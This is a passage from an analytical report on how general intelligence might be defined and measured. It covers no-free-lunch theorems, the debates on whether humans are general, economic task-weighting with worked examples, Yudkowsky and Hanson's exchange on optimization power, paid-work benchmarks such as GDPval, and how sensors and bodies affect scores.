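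The two versions differ in a property called closure under permutation. Moving the prize to another box always produces another allowed problem in the first version, but can produce a problem that never occurs in the second. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when the problems in a finite set are equally likely, all search methods do equally well if and only if the set is closed under permutation. Very few possible sets have this property, and sets of practical problems probably don't.

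### When every agent gets the same score

Hibbard proved a similar result for agents that act and receive rewards. His environments have a finite number of states, and in each state, each action leads to a particular next state, observation and reward. He assumes that an environment never returns to an earlier state, and he weights all environments with the same number of states equally. Every agent then scores the average of the possible rewards. For example, if the possible rewards are 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random and the cleverest possible agent both score 0.5.

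The proof pairs each environment that gives a reward of 1 for some action in some state with another that is identical except that it gives 0 there. The agent's experience is the same in both until it takes that action, so it cannot tell beforehand which one it is in. Across all the environments, each possible reward is therefore equally common at every step, whatever the agent does.

If states could recur, an agent could remember which action had worked and repeat it. Hibbard argues that the physical universe also never returns to exactly the same state, because of the second law of thermodynamics. People can still learn from experience because similar situations tend to have similar outcomes. Weighting all environments equally removes this advantage, since for every environment where similar situations have similar outcomes, there are others where they don't. Hibbard concludes that a useful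 measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

### What the uniform average assumes

Averaging uniformly over all possible problems amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything. In the oatmeal example, the 100th bowl would be as likely to be bad as good even after 99 tasty ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore think it matters little that all methods are equal on average.

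Wolpert says that his theorems do not recommend a uniform average. He argues that anyone who prefers one method to another needs an assumption about which problems will come up. Knowing that the real world is not uniform isn't enough. If the probabilities in the table were 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, they would be just as far from uniform as before, but switching would be right 80% of the time and copying only 20%. He also proved that all search methods do equally well on average across every possible set of probabilities.

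That second average is also uniform, so the same objection applies to it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert should have to justify assuming uniformity, rather than leave others to disprove it.

Universal intelligence avoids the no-free-lunch theorems by giving simpler environments more weight. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter used similar weights to argue against the theorems for learning. Wolpert replies that they simply assumed a particular set of probabilities, which the theorems allow. He is right, and the same choice of probabilities makes an agent's score depend on the reference machine.

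Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker result that doesn't need an average. For every rule that makes predictions from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. For example, copying fails whenever the two labels differ, and switching succeeds. If "everything" includes every possible situation, this result does rule out a system that is good at everything.

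Some systems can still be better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by Gordon Belot about learners that predict endless sequences. For every learner in this setting, there is another that does well in all the same situations and in some others too, so none is the best.

The theorems also don't imply that AGI is impossible. AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI safety, points out that an AGI has to do well only in our universe, which has a great deal of structure. The problems it fails at could be random sequences or traps designed to defeat it. This is a good answer to the claim that AGI is impossible, but it is less help in measuring general intelligence, because whoever measures it still has to decide which problems in our universe count and how much.

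### The argument that humans are specialized

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the computer scientist Yann LeCun, use the theorems as part of a broader argument that even human intelligence isn't general. They answer two arguments that it is. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as plan, move around and think abstractly. They reply that the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that people can learn to specialize in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. They reply that even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that some animals have skills people lack, such as echolocation. They think people define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans are general.

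Their explanation is that evolution made people good at what their survival required. Walking feels easy to people but is hard for machines, while chess is the reverse. This contrast is known as Moravec's paradox. On this account, people think their own intelligence is general because they don't notice the tasks they are bad at.

The chess example concerns how well people do a task, not how many tasks they can do. Someone who has learned chess, plumbing and medicine has a wide range of skills, even if a machine could do each one better. Echolocation is better evidence that people's range is limited, though it depends partly on having the right body.

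Goldfeder and colleagues also propose three tests for a definition of AGI. It should be feasible, so that some system could satisfy it. It should be consistent, so that a definition that claims to be about generality is in fact general. And it should be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because it covers all computable environments. They reject another definition, matching the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, as inconsistent because human abilities aren't general. OpenAI's definition, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, appears twice in their list under different names, first as inconsistent and then as unassessable, though they do say that some definitions have more than one fault.

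The first two tests together exclude every possible definition, because one that covers all tasks is infeasible and one that covers fewer is inconsistent. Both results depend on Goldfeder and colleagues taking "general" to mean "universal". The word is weaker in ordinary use, where a hospital can be called general even though it doesn't treat animals. They reply that wording matters when it sets the goal of a whole field, since researchers who believe humans are general may aim only to imitate them. That is a good reason to choose a different goal, but it doesn't make a more limited definition inconsistent.

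### Dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that being good at everything is infeasible because a system has only finite energy. If it spreads that energy over more and more tasks, the amount for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at them.

If a system divides its energy equally, the energy per task does approach zero as the number of tasks grows, but its performance need not fall. A child who learns to add by carrying digits can add any two numbers, given enough paper. Divided equally among the infinitely many possible sums, the effort of learning is zero for each, but the child can still get them right because one method works for all of them. The argument works only if tasks have nothing in common, so that learning one doesn't help with another.

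Real tasks lie in between. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share a structure, and they cite evidence that it can hurt when the tasks compete for a model's capacity. They expect an AI that folds both proteins and laundry to be worse at folding proteins than a specialist, unless it develops specialized parts. But a system with a specialized part for each task could still do both. Whether it could match the specialists depends on its capacity and how much the tasks interfere with each other, and this has to be tested experimentally.

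A finite number of environments determines almost all of a system's universal intelligence score, so the infinite number of tasks is also less of a problem for this measure than it seems.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people only imagine themselves to be general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns. But he calls a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and the largest AI models are approximately general in this sense, like a Turing machine, an idealized computer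 with unlimited memory.

No program can be good at literally everything. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, someone can write a second program that runs the first and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program will get every digit wrong, however much time and memory it has.

However, a universal Turing machine can carry out any program it is given. A patient person with enough paper can do the same, and could in principle play chess as well as the best computer by working through its program by hand. If the program examined a million positions before each move and the person needed a minute for each position, a single move would take almost two years.

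A cheap pocket computer with unlimited extra memory would also be general in this sense, so the definition isn't much use for ranking systems. An earlier argument for AGI has the same limitation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Noema, 2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig compare the language models of the time to ENIAC, a computer built in 1945. ENIAC was extremely slow by modern standards, but unlike earlier machines it could run programs with loops and conditional instructions, which made it general-purpose. They argue that language models are likewise already general, even though later ones will be much better. If so, a system either has generality or lacks it, and the important differences between general systems are in speed, memory and skill.

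LeCun says people are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore many sequences of moves. Goldfeder and colleagues add that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, their finite memory, time and attention limit them to a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Any system can learn only a tiny fraction of possible tasks, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a task is to answer yes or no about objects that each have 300 yes-or-no features. There are 2^300 different objects, or about 2 × 10^90. Memorizing an arbitrary set of answers takes one bit per object, and most sets have no pattern that would make them much shorter to store. Hibbard cites an estimate that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits of information. So neither a brain nor a machine could learn most of these tasks, and nobody would have a use for answers that follow no pattern. The calculation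 is therefore not evidence that people are more specialized than machines.

Hassabis's examples are more persuasive than his definition. He points out that human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. But humans didn't evolve to fly aircraft, so either that range is very broad or people can go well beyond it. Human abilities can cover a tiny share of all computable tasks and still be far broader than any other animal's. Much of the disagreement is about which of these comparisons "general" should refer to.

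### No domains of stupidity

The blogger and AI researcher Stuart Armstrong accepts that the theorems rule out a truly general intelligence. In *General intelligence test*, he proposes a less demanding definition, under which a general intelligence is one that doesn't behave stupidly in an unfamiliar environment. He sees the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, as an attempt to catch the machine being stupid. But a developer could build a program specifically to pass that test, so he would keep the choice of test secret, take it from outside the machine's area of competence, and even change the rules partway through.

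This replaces an average with something close to a minimum, because one stupid performance is enough to fail. In the invented scores for chess, plumbing and writing at the start of this report, the chess program's lowest score was 0, the plumber's was 20 and the language model's was 10. The plumber would do best, and we wouldn't need to weight the tasks. But the result would still depend on which tasks are on the list.

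In the comments, some readers pointed out that Armstrong hadn't defined "stupidly". Others said that humans would fail the test even on ordinary unfamiliar tasks, such as finding a typo in a web page's code. One asked what use a definition has if nothing satisfies it. Armstrong agreed that the idea was not yet well defined and that people are stupid in many areas. He treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, and he thinks groups of people with computers and enough time have much more of it than individuals do.

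One commenter imagined a world in which whatever has happened before becomes less likely to happen again. Anyone who learned from experience in the usual way would seem to do badly there. Another commenter replied that people would notice the pattern and adjust. They would then be using the switching rule from the table, because experience had taught them that it works. That works only if the reversals continue reliably, so even this world must be regular in some way for anyone to learn in it.

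Someone who loses money betting on fair coin flips hasn't missed anything that a cleverer person would have seen. A definition of stupidity could allow for this by calling an agent stupid only if it does much worse than another agent could have done with the same information. But by the weaker no-free-lunch result, some other rule always does well where a given rule fails, even if only by luck. A tester would then have to decide which successes count as intelligent, which again requires a view about which patterns are likely.

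### The claim that current models already qualify

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence, which they define informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, they look for breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each. They don't require perfection, mastery of every task, humanlike thinking or superhuman ability, since no individual person has all of these.

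Chen and his colleagues divide the evidence for general intelligence into three levels. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They argue that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

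Weak evidence is often enough to judge a person's intelligence because we know a lot about other people. Someone who can solve olympiad problems can almost certainly follow simple directions or notice that a question makes no sense. The correlations between human abilities help justify such inferences, but they may not apply to a language model. In a related objection, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so it matters whether the answers came from a human brain. Such a table is far too big to build, but a model trained on similar problems raises the same doubt on a smaller scale. Testers can reduce that doubt by using new problems.

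The philosopher Daniel Story noticed a tension in the definition. Chen and his colleagues use human tasks as the standard, but they dismiss the demand for physical skill as a bias towards humans. They can avoid this tension by saying that motor control isn't a cognitive task, but then their definition depends heavily on what "cognitive" includes.

Their claim also conflicts less with LeCun's than it appears to. Chen says that if individual humans have general intelligence, then current models do too. LeCun could accept this and conclude that neither has it. Chen and his colleagues call the view that general intelligence doesn't exist coherent and interesting, but they set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. Kenny Easwaran, also a philosopher, sees setting it aside as the important step in their argument. That step is reasonable in an article about whether machines have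 caught up with people, but it means the article provides no evidence that general intelligence is a single ability.

It doesn't offer a way to measure one either. Chen and his colleagues say that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, and they rely on clear cases, such as a human, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply, describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI can have it in one sense and not in another. A model might match people on most of these abilities and fall far short on the rest. Whether that counts as "almost all" depends on how one counts the tasks.

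### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, proposes to settle such questions by requiring anyone who claims that a system is an AGI to state which tasks they mean, how likely each task is, how they score performance, and what resources the system may use. Majumdar then sets nine requirements. One is breadth, which means that the system succeeds on a large enough share of tasks drawn from the stated distribution. Others include learning from earlier tasks, coping with small changes to a task, and accurately judging its own chances of success.

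He argues that no claim about AGI makes sense without a distribution over tasks. To prove that the choice of distribution matters, he puts all the probability on a task that the system does well, and then all of it on one that it does badly. The system meets the breadth requirement in the first case but not in the second. The result is correct, but it follows almost immediately from a definition that already refers to the distribution. He also doesn't check all the other requirements, such as the one that practice on earlier tasks improves performance on later ones. A system could fail that requirement even on a task it does well.

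Majumdar's more dramatic results don't follow from his proofs. He claims that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can stop a system from being an AGI. Suppose the breadth requirement allows failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 1%. If someone replaces 1% of the distribution with a task it always fails, its failure rate rises to about 2%, which is still allowed. They would have to replace just over 4% to make it fail the requirement. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the system is already at the limit.

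A similar problem affects his theorem about small changes to tasks, such as rewording the instructions. He claims that a system fails the robustness requirement if a change makes its performance noticeably worse on any share of tasks above zero. But the requirement allows some share of exceptions. If it allows 5% and a rewording hurts performance on 1% of tasks, the system passes. The proof works only if the requirement allows no exceptions.

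Another theorem is correct but doesn't support the conclusion Majumdar draws from it. He shows that a system's worst average score, over all possible distributions on a finite list of tasks, equals its score on its worst task, and he concludes that generality can't be independent of the distribution. But the score on the worst task is itself a measure that doesn't depend on the distribution. A system that scores at least 0.6 on every task averages at least 0.6 however the tasks are weighted. Majumdar objects elsewhere that one unfair task could ruin such a score. This is a real disadvantage, which Armstrong's test shares, but it doesn't make the measure impossible.

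Finally, Majumdar claims that no program can reliably determine whether a system is an AGI, and therefore that no system can certify its own generality. He relies on Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property that some programs have and others lack. The theorem depends on including programs that may never stop, but Majumdar's systems have to stay within a fixed budget of time and memory. If there is a finite list of tasks and each has a time limit, a tester can in principle run the system on all of them and count the successes, though this might take far too long in practice.

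Majumdar also calls it a category error to predict when AGI will arrive. But such a prediction is meaningful within his own framework if the forecaster specifies the tasks, their probabilities, the resources and the pass mark. The framework gives no reason to prefer one set of tasks and probabilities to another.

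## Weighting tasks by what they pay

A general measure requires a basis for counting some tasks more than others. Economic weighting counts each task in proportion to what people pay for it. These weights are easier to find than those of universal intelligence, because statistical agencies publish how many people work in each occupation and what they earn. But pay changes for many reasons unrelated to the system being tested, so the system's score can rise or fall while its abilities stay the same.

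### From program length to wages

One can build an economic measure by keeping the sum in Legg and Hutter's formula and replacing the weights based on program length:

E(π) = Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is how often agent π succeeds at task μ, and w(μ) is what people pay for that task divided by what they pay for all the tasks together. The weights add up to 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

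Suppose an economy has only three occupations. The wage bill in this invented example is the total that employers pay everyone in an occupation.

| Occupation | Wage bill | P's success rate | Q's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 60 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Plumbing | 30 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Poetry | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Agent P scores 0.54 + 0.03 + 0.05, or 62%. Agent Q scores 0.24 + 0.27 + 0.06, or 57%. P leads even though Q is better at two of the three occupations.

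Now suppose that automation cuts the wage bill for bookkeeping from 60 to 6. The total wage bill falls to 46, P's score drops to 29%, and Q's rises to 77%, although neither agent's abilities have changed. Q scores higher than P once the bookkeeping bill falls below 50.

If P is the program that made bookkeeping cheap, its own success has more than halved its score. A designer could prevent this by fixing the weights at their values in one year, as statisticians do when they track prices with a fixed basket of goods. P would then keep its lead, but the scores would reflect an economy that no longer exists. Someone would also have to choose the year, and weights from 1800 would make farm work dominate the scores.

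A high economic score also doesn't require general ability. A program that always succeeds at bookkeeping and always fails at everything else would score 60% in the original economy, which is more than Q.

### Jobs, likely environments and "most" work

In 2005, the American computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a simpler test based on paid work, the "employment test", to replace the Turing test. AI programs pass it if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. According to the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, he suggested measuring progress towards human-level AI by the share of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. He didn't want engineers to raise this share by writing a separate program for each job, and argued instead for "educable" systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, as people can.

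Nilsson meant physical jobs too. The examples in his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), include a cleaner and a roofer's helper as well as a computer programmer and a financial examiner. In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers the employment test even more demanding than Ben Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot has to enrol at a university and earn a degree. No human could pass the employment test in full, since nobody can do every job.

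Nilsson's fraction counts jobs, not wages, so it depends on how work is divided into jobs. If the three occupations above count equally, Q leads P by 63% to 50%. If the official list splits bookkeeping into payroll, invoicing and tax returns, and each agent is as good at these as at bookkeeping in general, P leads by 66% to 54%. Weights based on wages avoid this problem because the three new occupations share the old wage bill, so their total weight stays the same.

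Goertzel proposed a more general formula in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). His "pragmatic general intelligence" measures how well an agent achieves goals in environments, relative to a distribution over goals and another over environments. He aimed to model the intelligence of humans and practical AI systems, which combine some universality with specialization in particular environments and goals. A second version also adjusts for the computing resources the agent uses.

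Economic weighting fits this scheme if the designer bases the distributions on payments. But the tasks an agent is most likely to meet are not always the ones that pay the most. People climb stairs and make small talk unpaid every day, while few people ever perform heart surgery, which pays well. Weighting tasks by how often people meet them would therefore give very different results from weighting them by pay.

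Goertzel defines a separate "degree of generality" to distinguish general AI from narrow AI. An economic measure needs something similar if it is supposed to show generality, since the bookkeeping program beat Q with only one skill.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is a threshold rather than a score, and where it lies depends on what "most" refers to. In the three-occupation economy, bookkeeping is most of the work by wages but only a third of it by number of occupations. A system that outperformed people only at bookkeeping would therefore qualify as AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to occupations.

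The threshold can also change over time. If AI makes some work so cheap that people earn little from it, a larger share of pay will go to work that AI does badly. A system could then qualify as AGI one year but not a few years later, unless the definition specifies which year's work counts.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that OpenAI's definition is impossible to assess because a tester would have to compare machines with people on an ever-growing set of tasks. The set does grow, but a tester could sample paid work instead of including every task, just as statisticians estimate inflation from a sample of goods and revise it as people start to buy new ones. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can learn to exceed humans at "anything important" that humans can do. Testing for that would also require a list of important tasks, and pay is at least a public criterion for choosing them.

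### Yudkowsky and Hanson on economic measures

In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated, in blog posts and comments, whether economics could help measure intelligence. Yudkowsky wanted a measure that would apply to any mind, whatever its goals. In *Optimization* (2008), he asks how rarely a random choice would satisfy an agent's own preferences as well as the agent did.

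For example, suppose there are 1,024 ways to arrange a desk, and an agent chooses its fourth favorite. Only four arrangements are at least that good, so a random choice would do as well once in 256 tries. Yudkowsky takes the base-2 logarithm of 256 and gets 8 bits of "optimization power". An agent with 20 bits can achieve a result that a random choice would match about once in a million tries.

Yudkowsky distinguished this power from intelligence, which he described as "efficient optimization", and suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. Evolution, for example, has produced butterflies, which human engineers can't yet build, but it needed billions of years and an entire planet of organisms. One commenter pointed out that if resources are ignored, the best method is usually to try every possibility.

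Hanson pointed out that any behaviour can look like a success unless one restricts the preferences an agent might have. A vase that falls off a shelf has succeeded perfectly if it wanted to be in pieces on the floor. Yudkowsky replied that one should attribute preferences to something only if doing so improves one's predictions. Someone playing against Deep Blue can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win, so it is useful to treat it as wanting to win. Treating the vase as wanting to break adds nothing to what one can already predict from gravity.

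When Yudkowsky set out the measure more fully in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Hanson asked how intelligence defined this way differs from wealth and power. A rich person can get a house that matches her wishes in many details by paying an architect and a builder. By Yudkowsky's basic measure, she has hit a tiny target. Dividing by resources reduces her score, but it requires adding up money, time and other people's labour, which come in different units.

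Hanson also thought that dividing by resources made little sense. He recommended using a production function instead, which economists use to describe how output depends on inputs. For an intelligent system, it would give the output on a particular task for each combination of the system's features and inputs such as computation.

Yudkowsky's own example shows why a simple ratio of optimization to computation can mislead. One mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, so both achieve 40 bits per trillion operations. But each extra bit halves the size of the target, so an 80-bit target is about a trillion times as hard to hit by luck as a 40-bit one. If checking a guess took one operation, random guessing would achieve about 40 bits with a trillion operations and only about 41 with two trillion. The first mind may therefore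 be no better than random guessing, while the second is far better. Yudkowsky agreed that the two may not be equally well designed and that his division was "handwaving".

A production function avoids this mistake because it records output at every level of resources, but it doesn't produce one number. Suppose one system's output is 10 times the square root of its computing budget, and another's is twice its budget. With a budget of 4, the first produces 20 units and the second 8. With a budget of 100, they produce 100 and 200. The first system produces more below a budget of 25 and the second produces more above it, so neither is better at every scale.

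Hanson wanted to look at how fast output rises as each input or feature changes. Yudkowsky replied that this just divides a small increase in output by a small increase in resources, and he doubted that it was much less naive than dividing the totals. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he conceded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs of minds have no definite ranking. Hanson's approach also leaves two minds unranked when their output curves cross, so in this respect the two views were closer than the argument about division suggests.

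### Why prices didn't satisfy Yudkowsky

Economists can combine very different inputs and outputs by valuing them all at market prices. Yudkowsky objected that "a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations." He thought using market prices only passes the problem to someone else, who still has to judge what things are worth and may judge badly.

This problem matters less when the question is which worker an employer should hire, because the employer has to pay market prices whether or not they are sensible. But Yudkowsky also wanted to ask how intelligent a whole human economy is. One can't answer that with the economy's own prices, because the economy may have got them wrong. A more capable system might value the same resources very differently.

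He considered using a mind's own valuations instead. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that a well-designed AI would balance its resources, so that moving a little computing power from one task to another would bring no gain. Each resource would then have a definite value to that AI. But if a mind would give up one unit of memory for two units of processing power, an observer couldn't tell from the trade whether memory is really worth twice as much or the mind is bad at using processors.

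Prices also don't solve the problem of comparing agents with different goals. A tester can't directly compare how satisfied two agents are, because the units are arbitrary. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities (numbers that represent how much it values each outcome) by 5 leaves its preferences unchanged. Payments have a common unit, but they measure what buyers want. A brilliant agent that cares only about proving theorems nobody will pay for would have an economic score of zero if it refused all other work.

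Defenders of economic weighting can reply that they are measuring what an agent could do for others if it tried. This reply is reasonable for machines built to carry out instructions. It works less well for animals, or for an AI whose designers gave it other goals, and Yudkowsky wanted a measure that also covered these.

He also warned against extrapolating from the value of intelligence in the job market. Data on what employers pay for a higher IQ cover only differences between humans, and he asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run their hedge fund. The labour market may give no guidance about minds far less or far more capable than any employee.

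However, market prices handle one case better than Yudkowsky's measure does. A commenter compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ, so the only solutions are all zeros and all ones. This counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, although a very short program can do it. In the second, the digits must form a pleasant song when played as a music file. Many more outputs meet this goal, so it counts as fewer bits, but it is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people immediately see a short program for it, and that it would be harder for someone who could only try random outputs. Even so, market prices would rank the song higher, because people pay composers and don't pay for 10 million zeros.

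### When pay is a poor guide to ability

Pay often doesn't reflect ability in ordinary economies too. A nanny earns a wage for looking after a child, while a parent earns nothing for the same work. If two parents paid each other to look after each other's children, childcare would get more weight in the measure without anyone doing more of it or getting better at it.

A designer can assign a value to unpaid work in at least two ways. An hour of childcare by a surgeon is worth perhaps $20 at the rate a nanny would charge, and perhaps $200 at the rate the surgeon could have earned in the operating theatre. The economic weights then depend on which standard the designer chooses and cannot simply be looked up.

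A system that is good at fraud or at extorting money from hacked companies could earn a lot, but it seems wrong to give it a high score for usefulness. Excluding harmful work requires judging which payments should count, and the law is an imperfect guide because it differs between countries. This objection is weaker if the score is meant to measure intelligence, since planning a successful fraud can take as much ability as planning an honest business.

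Scarcity distorts the weights in a different way. If a new licensing rule halves the number of plumbers and triples their hourly pay, the wage bill for plumbing rises by half, although the work is no harder. Nobody earns a living by recognising their friends or following a conversation, because nearly everyone can do these things. An economic measure, like the general factor in human test scores, therefore gives no direct weight to abilities that all humans share, even though machines may lack them. It captures some of them indirectly, because a receptionist who couldn't follow a conversation would fail at the job.

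A task's weight also depends on the buyer's wealth. A task that rich people want done can outweigh one that many poor people need, because the poor can't pay much for it. It is hard to see why the distribution of money should affect an estimate of how intelligent a machine is.

Total spending on a task also differs from its total value. Water is essential, but where it is plentiful an extra litre is worth little, so people spend only a small share of their income on it. METR's *Task substitution and uplift details* uses the standard economic method to value a fall in the cost of a task. The gain to users is the area under the demand curve (the graph of how much they buy at each price) between the old price and the new one. This gain is at least the price cut times the old quantity and at most the price cut times the new quantity.

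Suppose AI cuts the price of translation from $50 an hour to $10, and people buy 300 hours instead of 100. They gain at least $40 × 100, or $4,000, and at most $40 × 300, or $12,000. Yet their spending on translation falls from $5,000 to $3,000. A measure that weights tasks by what they pay would therefore give translation less weight after a change that made it much more useful to people.

The best reply to these objections is that a measure of usefulness should change with demand. After the bookkeeping bill falls to 6, someone who can get only one agent and wants it to do a cross-section of the remaining paid work should choose Q, so a score that still ranked P higher would be misleading. Current weights also suit estimates of how much of today's payroll a machine could replace, provided nobody treats the result as an estimate of how much better off people would be.

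This defense of economic weighting makes the score partly a measure of the market. P's drop from 62% to 29% correctly shows that fewer employers need what P can do, but it isn't evidence that P has become less intelligent. Tracking ability over time requires either fixed weights or a separate score for each occupation.

### Testing AI on paid work

Two recent tests measure how well AI systems do paid work. One is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. OpenAI chose 44 occupations with high total wages and mostly digital work from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). The occupations include accounting, law, nursing and software development. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. There are 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and a typical one takes an expert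 about seven hours.

OpenAI based its main results on 220 of these tasks, five from each occupation. Experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which was which. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred its work or called a tie. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch, with 47.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 38.8%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

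Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests AI agents on 240 complete projects collected from freelancers, mostly through the website Upwork. The projects include product designs, architectural plans, animations and video games, and took the freelancers an average of about 29 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

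GPT-5 therefore scored more than 20 times as high on one test as on the other, within about a month. Differences in the kinds of work partly explain the gap. Many GDPval tasks ask for a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models can produce fairly easily. The freelance projects more often require specialised design software and the ability to check how something looks, sounds or moves.

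The length of a project matters too. Suppose a project has four parts, a model has a 38.8% chance of doing each one acceptably, and success on one part doesn't affect its chances on the others. The chance that all four are acceptable is 0.388⁴, or about 2.3%. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but the calculation shows how a model could do fairly well on separate tasks and still almost never finish a whole project to a client's satisfaction.

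The standards also differ. An expert may prefer the model's report to a colleague's and still think it needs corrections before anyone can use it, while a client who pays for a finished animation can't use an incomplete one.

Neither headline score is an economic measure as the formula above defines it. GDPval uses wages to choose occupations but gives each occupation the same number of tasks, so an occupation with ten times the wage bill of another counts the same. The Remote Labor Index's main score counts a cheap project as much as an expensive one. Mazeika and colleagues also calculated what each agent would have earned. Manus did worse by that measure than on the main score, earning a little over 1% of the roughly $144,000 available, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

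Weighting the GDPval results by each occupation's wage bill would be easy, but the total would still cover only part of the economy. According to *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, the economist Matthew Barnett used a language model to classify tasks and estimated that people could do about 34% of them remotely. Both tests leave out most of the remaining tasks, including nearly everything a plumber does.

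## How sensors, bodies and tools affect the score

A plumber needs eyes and hands as well as knowledge, so her success rate partly measures her body. A robot's score also depends partly on its body, and the score of a language model that can act only through the software around it depends partly on that software. It is often hard to tell how much of a score is due to a system's thinking rather than its equipment.

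### The body as a channel

Legg and Hutter want a measure that works for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, so their framework doesn't refer to particular senses or limbs. An agent acts by choosing symbols from a finite list, such as "left" and "right", and its observations are symbols such as "warm" and "cold". Anything that chooses symbols can be an agent, including a person pushing buttons on a keyboard.

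This makes the measure fairer in one respect. Legg and Hutter point out that people who test animals can easily favour species whose senses and movements resemble our own. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through other senses, so a rat might fail a visual version of a problem but pass one that uses odours. Similarly, David Wechsler added non-verbal questions to his IQ tests because he thought verbal ones put some intelligent people, such as the deaf, at a disadvantage.

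But reducing a body to two lists of symbols leaves a lot out. A fly and a dog have no list of actions in common, so a tester has to build an interface for each, and a bad interface lowers the score. The agent and the environment also take turns, so the environment doesn't change while the agent decides, however long that takes, whereas a real glass would keep falling. The framework also leaves out the possibility that an action drains the agent's battery or breaks its arm.

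Universal intelligence in effect treats the body as part of the environment. The same room counts as two environments if the agent sees it through a good camera and then a bad one. The formula includes both, so the score averages the performance of a controller (the part of a system that chooses its actions) over every computable body. This makes sense for a program, which engineers can connect to many machines, but less sense for a rat, whose brain has only ever worked in one body.

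### An object in one of eight places

Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of eight places, and an agent gets one guess. The agent reasons perfectly, but its sensor supplies only one bit of information, such as whether the object is in the left half. The sensor has two possible readings, so the agent can make at most two different guesses, which cover only two of the eight places. It therefore finds the object at most 25% of the time.

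The second agent sees the exact place but is careless. It acts on what it sees 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing. It therefore succeeds 2.4 times as often as the perfect reasoner.

The second agent is more capable at this task, if "capable" refers to what a system gets done. The first is arguably more intelligent, because it makes the best possible use of the information it has. It would never miss if it had the second agent's sensor. With n places and a sensor that supplies k bits, even perfect reasoning can't raise the success rate above 2^k/n (or 100%, if that is lower).

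A small change to the rules reverses the ranking. If the first agent can aim its sensor and look three times before it guesses, it can narrow eight places to four, then two, then one. It succeeds every time, while the careless agent still succeeds 60% of the time. Good reasoning can make up for a poor sensor, but only if the agent has enough time and can control where it looks.

### Skills that took longest to evolve

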